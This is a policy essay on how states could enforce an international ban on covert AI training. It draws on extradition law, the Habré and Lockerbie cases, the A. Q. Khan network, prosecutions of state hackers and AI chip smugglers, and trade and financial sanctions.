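|---|---|
| Warrants issued | 14,071 |
| People arrested | 7,555 |
| People surrendered, as counted by the countries that sent them | 4,367 |
| People surrendered, as counted by the countries that received them | 5,450 |
| Refusals | 1,054 |
| – because the country agreed to enforce the sentence itself | 408 |
| – because the suspect had been absent from the trial | 189 |
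| – because the conduct was not a crime in both countries | 54 |
| – because of a risk to fundamental rights | 39 |

The Commission calculated that about 58 percent of arrests led to surrender. The true figure is probably higher, because the Netherlands reported 1,119 arrests but apparently no total for surrenders. Leaving out those arrests raises the share to about 68 percent. In the largest group of refusals, the prisoner served the sentence in the refusing country and so did not escape punishment.

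Even in this system, many warrants do not lead to surrender. The receiving countries counted 5,450 surrenders, equal to 39 percent of the warrants issued that year. This is a rough success rate, since some surrenders came from older warrants and police never find some suspects. If A had a 39 percent chance of getting custody of a suspect abroad, instead of the invented 20 percent used earlier, the expected time served on a ten-year sentence would rise from about three months to less than six.

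A researcher who lives openly in another EU country would be much easier to catch than a typical fugitive. A European arrest warrant might get such a person handed over in two months, while an ordinary extradition request takes several years.

Illegal AI training is not one of the 32 categories of crime exempt from the double criminality check. Computer-related crime is, but a prosecutor would have to argue that the category covers training a model on one's own chips. EU governments could add a new category, but only by unanimous vote.

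### When courts stop trusting each other

A judge who executes a European arrest warrant has to assume that the other country will treat the suspect fairly. EU members share a human-rights convention and a supreme court for EU law, which makes this easier to assume, but the assumption has still failed in some cases.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on arrest warrants from Hungary and Romania, where prisons were badly overcrowded. A judge must postpone surrender if there is a real risk of inhuman treatment, it held, and may end the case if the issuing country cannot remove that risk within a reasonable time. Two years later an Irish judge asked whether changes to Poland's courts meant that a suspected drug trafficker could not get a fair trial there. The EU court replied that general doubts about Polish judges did not justify refusing surrender unless the suspect personally faced a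 real risk of an unfair trial. Ireland eventually surrendered him.

Such refusals are still rare. Since 2016, courts have delayed or refused nearly 300 warrants because of risks to fundamental rights, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Annual refusals fell from 86 in 2021 to 39 in 2023, then rose again in 2024.

Political crimes also test trust between countries. German police arrested the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont in March 2018 on a Spanish warrant for rebellion and misuse of public money. Rebellion is not on the list of 32 categories, so the German court compared the two countries' laws. It found his conduct would not have been an equivalent crime in Germany and approved surrender only for misuse of public money. Under the speciality rule, Spain could not then have tried him for rebellion, and it withdrew the warrant.

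Some governments have also written the common rules into national law incorrectly. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Czechia and Hungary to the Court of Justice* announced legal action against both countries. One complaint was that Hungarian law forces judges to refuse a warrant for an unlisted offence if the conduct is not a crime in Hungary, whereas EU law requires that judges have a choice.

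The European warrant applies only between EU members. Britain negotiated a similar arrangement after leaving the EU, but Germany, France and several others now refuse to surrender their own citizens to Britain, even though British courts and prisons have hardly changed. A small group of close allies might copy the warrant for AI crimes, but the United States and China could not, because neither trusts the other's courts enough.

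### The duty to extradite or prosecute

An extradite-or-prosecute duty asks for less trust. A state may keep the suspect, but it must then submit the case to its own prosecutors.

The Hague hijacking convention of 1970 supplied the standard wording for extradite-or-prosecute clauses. Hijackings had become common in the late 1960s, and many hijackers chose destinations where they expected a welcome. Under Article 7, a country where a suspected hijacker is found must either extradite the person or submit the case for prosecution, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the hijacking took place. Its prosecutors must handle the case as they would any other serious crime.

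In 1987, police at Frankfurt airport arrested Mohammed Ali Hamadei, who had helped to hijack an American airliner two years earlier. The hijackers had murdered a US Navy diver on board. The United States wanted to try Hamadei, but kidnappers in Lebanon seized two West Germans after his arrest, and West Germany decided to prosecute him itself instead of extraditing him. A Frankfurt court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1989. Germany released him on parole in 2005 and he returned to Lebanon, where American police could not arrest him.

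It is hard to tell how much the duty deterred hijackers. Hijackings of American planes fell sharply in 1973, but in January of that year the United States had begun screening every passenger, which deters hijackers by making them less likely to succeed. In February it agreed with Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers that had not joined the convention, that each country would return hijackers or put them on trial. Cuba cancelled the agreement in 1976 after terrorists bombed a Cuban airliner. The episode is encouraging for an AI ban in one respect, because two hostile governments closed a haven that neither wanted to keep open.

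Negotiators have copied the Hague duty into many later treaties. A 2014 UN report quoted by the American Society of International Law found it in every specialised anti-terrorism convention since 1970. The 1984 Convention against Torture applied it to a crime usually committed by governments, which made it possible to prosecute officials who fled after losing power.

### Hissène Habré in Senegal

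Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. His government tortured prisoners systematically and carried out widespread political killings. After rebels overthrew him in December 1990, he settled in Senegal, which had joined the Torture Convention three years earlier.

Victims filed a complaint against Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in Senegal in January 2000, and a judge indicted him. Belgium, where some of the victims had become citizens, began its own investigation and asked for his extradition in 2005. The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012) recounts what happened next.

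| Period | What held up the case |
|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Senegalese courts said they could not try him because parliament had never passed the law that the convention required |
| 2005–2006 | A court in Dakar refused extradition because he had been a head of state; Senegal referred the matter to the African Union, which told it to hold a trial |
| 2007–2010 | Senegal changed its law and constitution, then said it could not afford the trial |
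| 2010 | A West African regional court ruled that only a special international tribunal could try him |
| 2011–2012 | Senegalese courts rejected two more Belgian requests and did not decide a third |

Belgium sued Senegal in 2009. It had already offered to share its investigation file, and it repeated the offer seven times, but Senegal's judges never sent the formal request needed to obtain the file.

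The court ruled against Senegal in July 2012. It found that a state must begin an inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory, and that Senegal should have done so by 2000 at the latest. Lack of money, the referral to the African Union and the rulings of Senegal's own courts did not excuse the delay. The convention sets no deadline for submitting a case to prosecutors, but the judges held that a state must do so within a reasonable time.

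The judges also explained that a state has a duty to submit the case to prosecutors, even if no other state has requested the suspect. Extradition is an option that releases the state from that duty. Belgium could therefore insist that Senegal act, but not that it extradite Habré.

Every party to the convention has a legal interest in seeing the others comply, so Belgium did not need to show that the torture had harmed it. Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists' *Chad* (2026) describes how other states, including Gambia in its genocide case against Myanmar, later used the same reasoning. Under an AI treaty with similar terms, any member could sue B for protecting the researcher, even if no part of the project took place on that member's territory.

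Senegal and the African Union created a special court within the Senegalese judicial system in February 2013 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The court heard 93 witnesses and sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in May 2016 for crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. An appeal court upheld the sentence the next year, and he died in custody in 2021.

The judgment was one of several reasons the trial took place. Victims had campaigned for years, the African Union supported a trial, and Senegal had elected a new president, Macky Sall, a few months before the court ruled. The trial began only after foreign donors had agreed to pay for much of it.

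The case took 16 years from the first complaint to the verdict, including more than three years for the lawsuit between the two governments. It was still worthwhile for crimes already committed, and it showed other dictators that exile might not protect them forever. But the same process would be far too slow to stop a covert AI project.

### What the duty leaves open

A state can fulfil its duty to extradite or prosecute without convicting anyone. The International Court of Justice confirmed that prosecutors may decide not to bring charges if the evidence is too weak. This protects innocent people and independent prosecutors, but it also gives a government that supports the suspect some room to suppress the case. Other states would have to prove that that state's prosecutors had acted in bad faith, probably without seeing their files.

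The duty also binds only states that have accepted it. Senegal did not have to prosecute torture that took place before it joined the convention in June 1987. A country that never signs an AI treaty would have no such duty.

A country may join a treaty and still avoid the International Court of Justice. The United States and China both joined the Torture Convention but opted out of the clause that let Belgium sue Senegal there. If they opted out of a similar clause in an AI treaty, no other member could use it to sue the two countries with the largest AI industries.

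### Lockerbie

Sometimes neither government will accept a trial in the other's courts. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Three years later, American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah.

Libya refused to surrender the Lockerbie bombing suspects. It argued that by investigating the men itself, it was complying with a 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage, which contains the same extradite-or-prosecute duty as the Hague convention. The United States and Britain did not trust Libya to prosecute its own agents. The UN Security Council demanded that Libya surrender the men and imposed sanctions. This overrode Libya's argument because duties under the UN Charter prevail over duties under other treaties.

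The deadlock lasted until 1998, when the United States and Britain offered a trial in the Netherlands. Three Scottish judges would hear the case under Scottish law, without a jury, at Camp Zeist, a former air base. Libya handed over the two men in April 1999. In January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah.

Libya could say that it had not handed its citizens to its enemies, while Britain kept its own judges and rules of evidence. The acquittal also made it harder to dismiss the court as a tool of the prosecuting governments. A neutral venue might also help in an AI case, for example if China wanted to try a researcher whom the United States would not extradite. But Libya accepted the compromise only after seven years of sanctions, and the suspects had no ongoing project to finish in that time.

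### A clause for an AI treaty

The Hague wording and the failures in the Habré case suggest what an AI treaty would need. One possible version is:

1. Each party shall give its courts power to try the offence whenever a suspect is on its territory, wherever the offence took place.
2. A party with reason to suspect someone on its territory shall open an inquiry within seven days, prevent the suspect from fleeing, and cut off the suspect's access to the chips and code under investigation.
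3. If the party does not extradite the suspect within 90 days, it shall submit the case to its prosecutors, without exception and whether or not another state has requested extradition. The prosecutors shall decide as they would for any other serious crime.
4. No party shall treat the offence as political. A party that refuses extradition because of the suspect's nationality, the place of the offence or a risk to the suspect's rights shall still follow paragraph 3.
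5. Other parties shall send their evidence within 30 days of a request. Any party may take a dispute to an arbitrator, who shall rule within 60 days.

The deadlines are examples. The older treaties have no equivalent of paragraph 2, because hijackers and torturers have usually finished their crimes before they reach a safe country. Any loss of access should require a judge's prompt approval, since the suspect may be innocent.

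Suppose B has accepted this clause and the researcher is a citizen of B. After A sends its evidence, B opens an inquiry and disconnects the researcher from the chips in C. B's constitution bars it from extraditing citizens, so B's prosecutors receive the case by day 90. They obtain the logs from C and the company's messages from A, then charge the researcher under B's law. If B had an arrangement like the European arrest warrant with A, the researcher might instead be in A's custody before day 90.

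The prosecutors might reasonably decide that the researcher did not know how large the run was and drop the case. They might also drop it because a minister told them to, and A could then ask the arbitrator to examine the decision. The arbitrator could find that B had broken the treaty but could not imprison the researcher. If B had never joined the treaty, A would have no arbitrator to ask, and the researcher could go back to work.

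## What happened to people in earlier covert networks

The expected penalty calculated earlier used an invented 20 percent chance of getting custody of a suspect abroad. Past networks that secretly made or bought forbidden technology give some idea of the real figure. The closest parallel to a private AI project is the group that sold nuclear weapons technology for the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Its members worked for profit in several countries, most of whose governments opposed the trade.

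### A. Q. Khan's suppliers

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm with access to secret designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan, ran its enrichment programme and built up a group of European suppliers. From the late 1980s the group also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called it "the Walmart of private sector proliferation", as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

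Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant, and the suppliers divided the work between countries. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, handled orders and money. The Swiss engineer Urs Tinner oversaw a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts, while his father Friedrich and brother Marco supplied equipment and expertise. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser's company built the pipework to feed gas to the centrifuges. His employee Daniel Geiges managed the project, and Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, provided the technology.

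Some members knew little about the customer at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), drawing on the journalist Steve Coll, reports that Geiges had been manufacturing for two years before he realised that the buyers must be in the Middle East. He carried on, and told Coll that a year's output might be enough for one bomb, so the buyers would have needed about two hundred years to catch up with Israel.

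The CIA infiltrated the network by recruiting the Tinners. Swiss prosecutors said there was evidence that the family had cooperated with American officials since at least June 2003 and had altered centrifuge parts so they would not work, according to Libya Business News' *3 Swiss guilty of aiding Libyan nuclear program* (2012). Journalists have dated Urs Tinner's first contact with the agency to about 2000. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had paid the family as much as $10 million.

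In October 2003 American and British officials persuaded the German owner of a cargo ship, the BBC China, to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors there found thousands of centrifuge parts that the Malaysian factory had made for Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme and then showed inspectors what it had bought, which helped investigators elsewhere identify the sellers. By then the network had been exporting centrifuge technology for about 16 years.

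### The fate of eight suspects

| Person | Country of the case | Arrest | Extradition | Conviction | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | House arrest from 2004 | None | None; pardoned in 2004 | About five years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | 2004 | None | None | About four years, without trial |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | 2004, in Switzerland | To Germany, 2005 | 2008 | Pretrial detention only |
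| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 2004, in Germany | To Switzerland, 2005 | 2012, 50 months | 1,536 days before trial |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 2005 | Not needed | 2012, 41 months | 1,237 days before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | 2005 | Not needed | 2012, two years suspended | A few months before trial |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 2004 | None | 2007, 18 years suspended | No prison term |
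| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 2004 | None | 2008, 13 years suspended | No prison term |

None of the eight went to prison after a conviction. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports that the two Tinner brothers' sentences almost exactly matched the time they had already spent in custody. In South Africa, Wisser made a plea deal before Geiges did. Geiges was gravely ill with cancer when he admitted five charges and promised to testify in other countries' cases, according to Expatica (2008).

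Enforcement broke down mainly after custody, when prosecutors tried to get evidence, convictions and substantial sentences. All eight lost their liberty at least briefly, if house arrest counts, and extradition succeeded within a year in both cases where European governments needed it.

### Why the penalties were light

Khan's own government protected him. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. Many Pakistanis regarded him as the man who had given the country the bomb, and a trial might have revealed how much the army knew about his sales. In 2009 a Pakistani court released him from house arrest, and he died in 2021.

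Several countries also lacked suitable laws. Pakistan passed its main export-control law in 2004 and the United Arab Emirates passed its own in 2007, both after the network was exposed. Malaysia had no general law controlling exports of this kind until 2010. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police cleared the company. The police held Tahir under a security law that allowed detention without trial, then released him without charge in 2008.

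Germany had tougher laws, including one that punished helping to develop nuclear weapons with up to 15 years in prison. But a diplomat told the Arms Control Association that prosecutors could not try Lerch for treason, apparently because of the terms of his extradition from Switzerland. His first trial collapsed in 2006 after a dispute over evidence that prosecutors had not disclosed.

The prosecutors in Lerch's case could not get much of the evidence from abroad. Time reported that the CIA and British intelligence were reluctant to share what they knew. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany and sent his written testimony instead. The court could not accept it because German law lets a defendant cross-examine accusers. South Africa refused to send two more of Lerch's associates. The prosecution dropped the more serious charges, and in 2008 the court convicted Lerch of lesser ones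 and released him.

The United States lobbied Switzerland not to indict the Tinners and to destroy sensitive evidence, according to DW. The Swiss government destroyed files in 2007, saying they included weapon designs too dangerous to keep, and their destruction helped delay the case for years. In the eventual plea bargain, prosecutors treated the family's work for the CIA as a reason for leniency. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* calls the American government a major beneficiary of the deal, because a trial would probably have exposed evidence it wanted to keep secret.

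Khan himself might have been arrested decades earlier. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to arrest him, because it wanted to watch what he did. If so, the agency gave up an early chance to stop him, and he went on to supply three countries.

Leniency towards the Tinners is easier to defend, because insiders in the network helped stop Libya from getting a bomb. A coalition enforcing an AI ban would probably make the same choice, since learning about a training run in time to stop it matters more than convicting the insider who revealed it. But recruits to the next project might then expect to trade information for leniency. That would weaken the deterrent effect of punishment, though it would also give organisers more reason to distrust their staff.

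### Li Fangwei

A supplier who stays in a protective country can avoid custody. American prosecutors accuse Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, of selling missile parts to Iran. Prosecutors in Manhattan first charged him in 2009, and in April 2014 federal prosecutors charged him with sanctions violations, money laundering and wire fraud. The US government also sanctioned eight of his companies and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest (Lundquist, 2014).

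American authorities do not appear to have announced Li's arrest in the twelve years since. A reward is most useful when nobody knows where the suspect is, but investigators already knew that he was based in the Chinese port of Dalian. They needed Chinese police to detain him, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

The 2014 case included business that Li allegedly did after the first indictment, so the earlier charges evidently did not stop him, though they may have made his work more expensive. Prosecutors said he used a series of front companies to keep trading in dollars, and in 2014 they seized almost $7 million of these companies' money from foreign banks' US accounts.

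### Hackers arrested on holiday

Hackers who work for governments are a better comparison for staff on a state-backed AI project. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) covers 24 American cases since 2014 in which prosecutors alleged, or the researchers had reason to believe, that a foreign state was responsible. The cases involved 93 people from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Police had arrested only 6 percent of them (five or six people).

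Even an arrest did not guarantee punishment. The United States pardoned one Iranian hacker as relations improved after the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents who were targeting the international chemical weapons inspectorate, but the Netherlands expelled them instead of putting them on trial. The Dutch prime minister explained that the case had not been a criminal inquiry.

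Police have since caught several more suspects, including three in 2025 and 2026. All three were in popular tourist destinations.

- **Xu Zewei**, a Chinese citizen, was in Milan when Italian police arrested him in July 2025. Italy extradited him almost ten months later. American prosecutors say he stole COVID-19 research on the orders of Chinese intelligence officers, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. He denies working for the Chinese government.
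- **Denis Obrezko**, a Russian, was in a hotel on the Thai island of Phuket in November 2025. Russian diplomats sought his return, and Moscow put him on an international wanted list, as Antoniuk reports in *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges over cyberespionage campaign*. He appeared in an American court in June 2026.
- **Amir Barati**, a citizen of Iran and Turkey, was on holiday in Montenegro in June 2026. Montenegro extradited him after about three months, according to Greig (2026), in *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro*.

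Most of their alleged accomplices have avoided arrest. Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still free in October 2026, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts. In August 2026 prosecutors charged Barati and 16 other members of an Iranian company, the Mabna Institute, with stealing research from hundreds of universities. Nine of the 17 had faced charges since 2018, according to Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). Barati is the only one of the 17 publicly known to be in custody.

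Some people in these networks may not have joined freely. Greig cites a report by the news outlet Iran International that Iran's intelligence ministry arrested Barati in 2010 and forced him to work for it for several years. He later left the country and became a Turkish citizen. A government could put similar pressure on AI researchers. Punishing coerced researchers would be less fair and less useful, but they might be more willing to become informants if they got out.

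### People who smuggle AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and since 2025 its prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases. Singapore has brought at least one. The table covers six of these cases. Most of the suspects have not been tried, so the charges against them are still allegations.

| Charges | Suspects arrested or in court | Other suspects |
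|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men, for fraud | None announced |
| California, August 2025 | Two Chinese nationals, arrested in California | None announced |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four men, arrested in the United States | None announced |
| Texas, December 2025 | A company owner who pleaded guilty; two men arrested in the United States | None announced |
| California, October 2026 | A company owner, over servers worth $300 million | None announced |
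| New York, March and December 2026 | Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, awaiting trial | Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a fugitive when first charged; Shuwei "Sam" Shao, charged in December |

The New York case involves employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that the group shipped servers with Nvidia chips to China, then showed American inspectors replicas, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao, a Chinese executive, used his own companies to hide that the orders were for customers in China and for a company called Megaspeed.

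Police made the known arrests in the countries that brought the charges, and no government appears to have extradited anyone in these six cases. Enforcement was easier because smugglers need someone close to the supplier. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four American cases. Someone has to order the servers, sign the forms and receive the goods, often in the United States, while the final customers in China face much less risk.

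A covert AI project that still needed new chips would have a similar weak point. Its buyers might be about as likely to be arrested as people who broke the ban domestically, while its researchers stayed safe in a haven. Arresting the buyers could slow the project but would do little to deter the researchers unless they expected to run out of chips.

In the Singapore case, prosecutors say the men lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Fraud is a crime under Singapore's own law, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, so Singapore can punish this without enforcing American export rules.

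### What Canada paid for arresting Meng Wanzhou

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police at Vancouver airport arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei and daughter of its founder. The United States had asked Canada to extradite her on fraud charges, accusing her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran.

Nine days later China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. In 2019 it blocked canola seed from two large Canadian exporters, saying shipments contained pests. An industry group estimated the cost to Canada at C$1.5 billion to C$2.4 billion by August 2020.

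Canada followed its normal legal process. In May 2020 a judge ruled that the case met the double criminality test, because deceiving a bank is fraud in Canada even though Canada did not have the same sanctions on Iran. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver while her lawyers fought extradition. In a September 2021 deal with American prosecutors, she admitted making untrue statements to the bank but did not plead guilty. She flew home, and China released the two Canadians the same day, after more than 1,000 days in detention. The prosecutors later dropped the charges.

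Canada suffered most from an American case that never reached trial. Soon after the arrest, President Trump said he might intervene if that helped him get a trade deal with China. This made Canada's position harder because Beijing could more easily argue that the case was political. Hinck and Maurer warned that similar extradition requests could put other American allies in the same position.

China's foreign ministry publicly criticised Italy's decision to extradite Xu, as The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* reports, but Italy does not seem to have faced anything like the pressure on Canada. Xu was allegedly a contractor, and China denies responsibility for this kind of hacking. The head of a national AI project would be much more valuable to a government than Xu and might get the same support as Meng. A small country would have a strong incentive not to arrest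 such a person at its airport.

### Charges without an arrest

Prosecutors often announce charges against people they do not expect to catch. The charges make travel risky and can cause suspects to lose foreign customers and bank accounts. Charges also give investigators a legal basis for seizing websites and servers. Hinck and Maurer list three cases in which the authorities took down networks of hijacked computers.

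Publishing names can expose other people. In 2018 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands named several Russian military intelligence officers. The investigative group Bellingcat used this information to search a vehicle registration list and found 305 people who appeared to work for the same agency.

The evidence that charges change a government's behaviour is weaker. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing companies' secrets. The charges seem to have added to the pressure that led China to agree in September 2015 not to carry out such thefts, but the agreement had broken down by late 2018. Hinck and Maurer conclude that charges have not been damaging enough to make hostile states stop. They compare charges to steady police work against organised crime, which reduces the gains without ending the activity.

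Others disagree about how much charges achieve, according to an article in Lawfare. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argue that charges failed against China, because the thefts continued. John Carlin, who oversaw the first cases at the Justice Department, defends charges as one of several tools that can work together. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the charges.

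Being charged might hurt an AI researcher more than an army hacker. Many leading researchers work outside the country where they were born, attend conferences abroad and could find well-paid jobs in several countries. An indictment would rule out much of this, and that prospect might deter people from joining a covert project. But for those who have already joined, a public charge removes a reason to leave. A coalition could reduce this problem by offering leniency to anyone who left the project and gave evidence.

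### Networks that nobody has found

Published cases include only the networks that investigators discovered, so the number that escaped detection is unknown. The expected-penalty formula accounts for those networks in the chance of detection. Their absence could still distort the custody figure, because careless groups are probably easier both to find and to arrest. If so, 6 percent would be too high for a well-run project.

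Court secrecy could make the figure too low. A Justice Department lawyer explained in The Record's *A conversation with the DOJ attorney who is exposing state-sponsored hackers* that prosecutors keep some charges secret while they think an arrest is possible. They may publish the charges once an arrest seems unlikely, so the public cases include an unusually large share of people who are hard to catch. Zero Day's *Arrest of Iranian Hacker Spotlights Iran's Movement into Economic Espionage* notes that the court file for the first Mabna case contains sealed documents from 2020, 2022 and 2025, which might concern unannounced arrests.

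The figure also rises with time. Barati's alleged crimes began in 2013, and police caught him 13 years later. A young researcher who joins a covert project could make a careless trip at any time over the following decades.

If 6 percent replaces the invented 20 percent, with the other figures unchanged, the expected time served on a ten-year sentence falls from about three months to less than four weeks. That estimate applies to people sheltered by a government. For a private network spread across cooperative countries, the Khan case suggests a much higher chance of arrest, followed by a good chance of a plea deal.

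## Putting pressure on a state that shelters a project

Foreign courts seldom get custody of people a government protects, so other states have to put pressure on the government itself. They can refuse to trade with it, discourage banks from dealing with it, intercept its shipments or pay it to cooperate. Governments have tried all four with earlier havens.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

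If only some countries had stopped making ozone-destroying gases such as CFC-11, manufacturers could have moved to the others and sold the gases back. The 1987 Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main gases from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. Members later agreed to ban imports from them of refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained the gases. Non-members were exempt if they could show they were obeying the treaty's limits.

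South Korea felt this pressure, according to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its factories supplied 36 percent of the ozone-depleting gases it used in 1989 and 52 percent a year later, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with the gases, even if the goods contained none. That threat may have helped to bring South Korea into the treaty in 1992. The next year the treaty's experts advised against such a ban, partly because the solvent used to clean circuit boards leaves no detectable trace, so nobody could have enforced it.

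In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban worked because other countries found it credible. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so targets have reason to doubt that the sanctions will last. Members had a selfish reason to enforce this ban, since it stopped production from moving to competitors abroad. Each new member also left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. In Barrett's account, members never had to carry out the threat.

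Trade pressure was not enough for India and China, which said they would join only if rich countries helped with the cost. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund of $160 million for the first three years, plus another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then rose quickly, and every UN member state now belongs. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the money from that of the trade ban.

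The ban's legal basis was the treaty itself. In an earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett thought the ban probably broke world trade rules against discrimination, although no country had complained. The main failure was smuggling. Traders passed off newly made gas as recycled gas, which members could still trade legally, and a ban aimed at non-members did not stop this. In 1997 members agreed to license all imports and exports.

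### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has about 40 members, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It puts pressure on countries with weak rules by naming them on two lists, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with them.

The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not ask banks to make extra checks on these countries. Banks pay attention anyway, and American regulators tell them to consider the lists when reviewing their policies. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

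The FATF's "black list" of the worst cases contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them.

An earlier version of the black list helped close a haven. In the 1990s the Pacific island of Nauru licensed about 400 banks that existed mostly on paper, and Russian criminals moved billions of dollars through them. The FATF listed Nauru in 2000 and called for countermeasures in 2001. Nauru abolished the banks and left the list in 2005. More recently, *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026) reports that these four countries left the grey list after tightening their rules.

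The lists have less effect on countries that are already isolated or too powerful to punish. Iran and North Korea have been under countermeasures for years. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Some governments also pass laws to get off the list and then barely enforce them. Much of the harm from listing falls on honest businesses and migrants sending money home.

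### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish marines in the Arabian Sea boarded the *So San*, a ship flying no flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought them, no law forbade the sale, and the United States let the ship go. President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to make such shipments easier to stop.

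More than 100 governments have since endorsed its principles. They promise to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. The initiative has no headquarters or budget, and it gives nobody new legal powers, so on the high seas a navy normally still needs permission from the state where a ship is registered before boarding it.

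The United States has signed boarding agreements with 11 states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which together register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a ship if Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer it within two hours.

In May 2011 an American destroyer intercepted the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize, on suspicion that it was carrying missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize agreed to an inspection, but the captain refused to let the Americans board. The destroyer followed the ship until it turned back to North Korea without delivering its cargo, and nobody faced trial.

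The initiative's main failure is that China has never joined, so members can rarely stop ships sailing under Chinese or North Korean flags. Its results are also hard to judge because governments keep most interceptions secret.

AI chips would be harder to intercept at sea than missiles. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored site, fit into two servers, which a smuggler can send by air. A coalition would probably gain more from agreements with trading hubs such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates than from searching ships. These agreements could include the same two-hour rule, so that inspectors could open a suspicious crate before its next flight.

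### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading slaves. Its navy patrolled the West African coast, but in 1817 a British judge ruled that it could not search a French ship in peacetime without France's consent. Britain therefore had to get consent by treaty and often paid for it, giving Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000 plus relief from a loan.

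The treaties set up mixed courts in ports such as Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro, with a judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one of the two countries. The courts could confiscate a ship and free the people on board, but they could not punish the crew. According to the legal scholar Jenny Martinez, they heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

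At first, most of these treaties let the navy seize a ship only if it found enslaved people on board, so captains waited offshore until they could load and leave quickly. An 1835 treaty with Spain let the courts condemn an empty ship if it carried equipment for the trade, such as shackles, planks for an extra deck or far more water than its crew needed. A ban on undeclared chip clusters similarly allows enforcement based on the equipment alone, without proof that anyone has used it for dangerous research.

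The main weakness of the British navy's campaign against the slave trade was that traders could change flags. The United States refused to let British officers search its ships until 1862, so slave traders from other countries sailed under the American flag. The navy freed about 160,000 people, roughly one in twenty of those shipped across the Atlantic after 1807.

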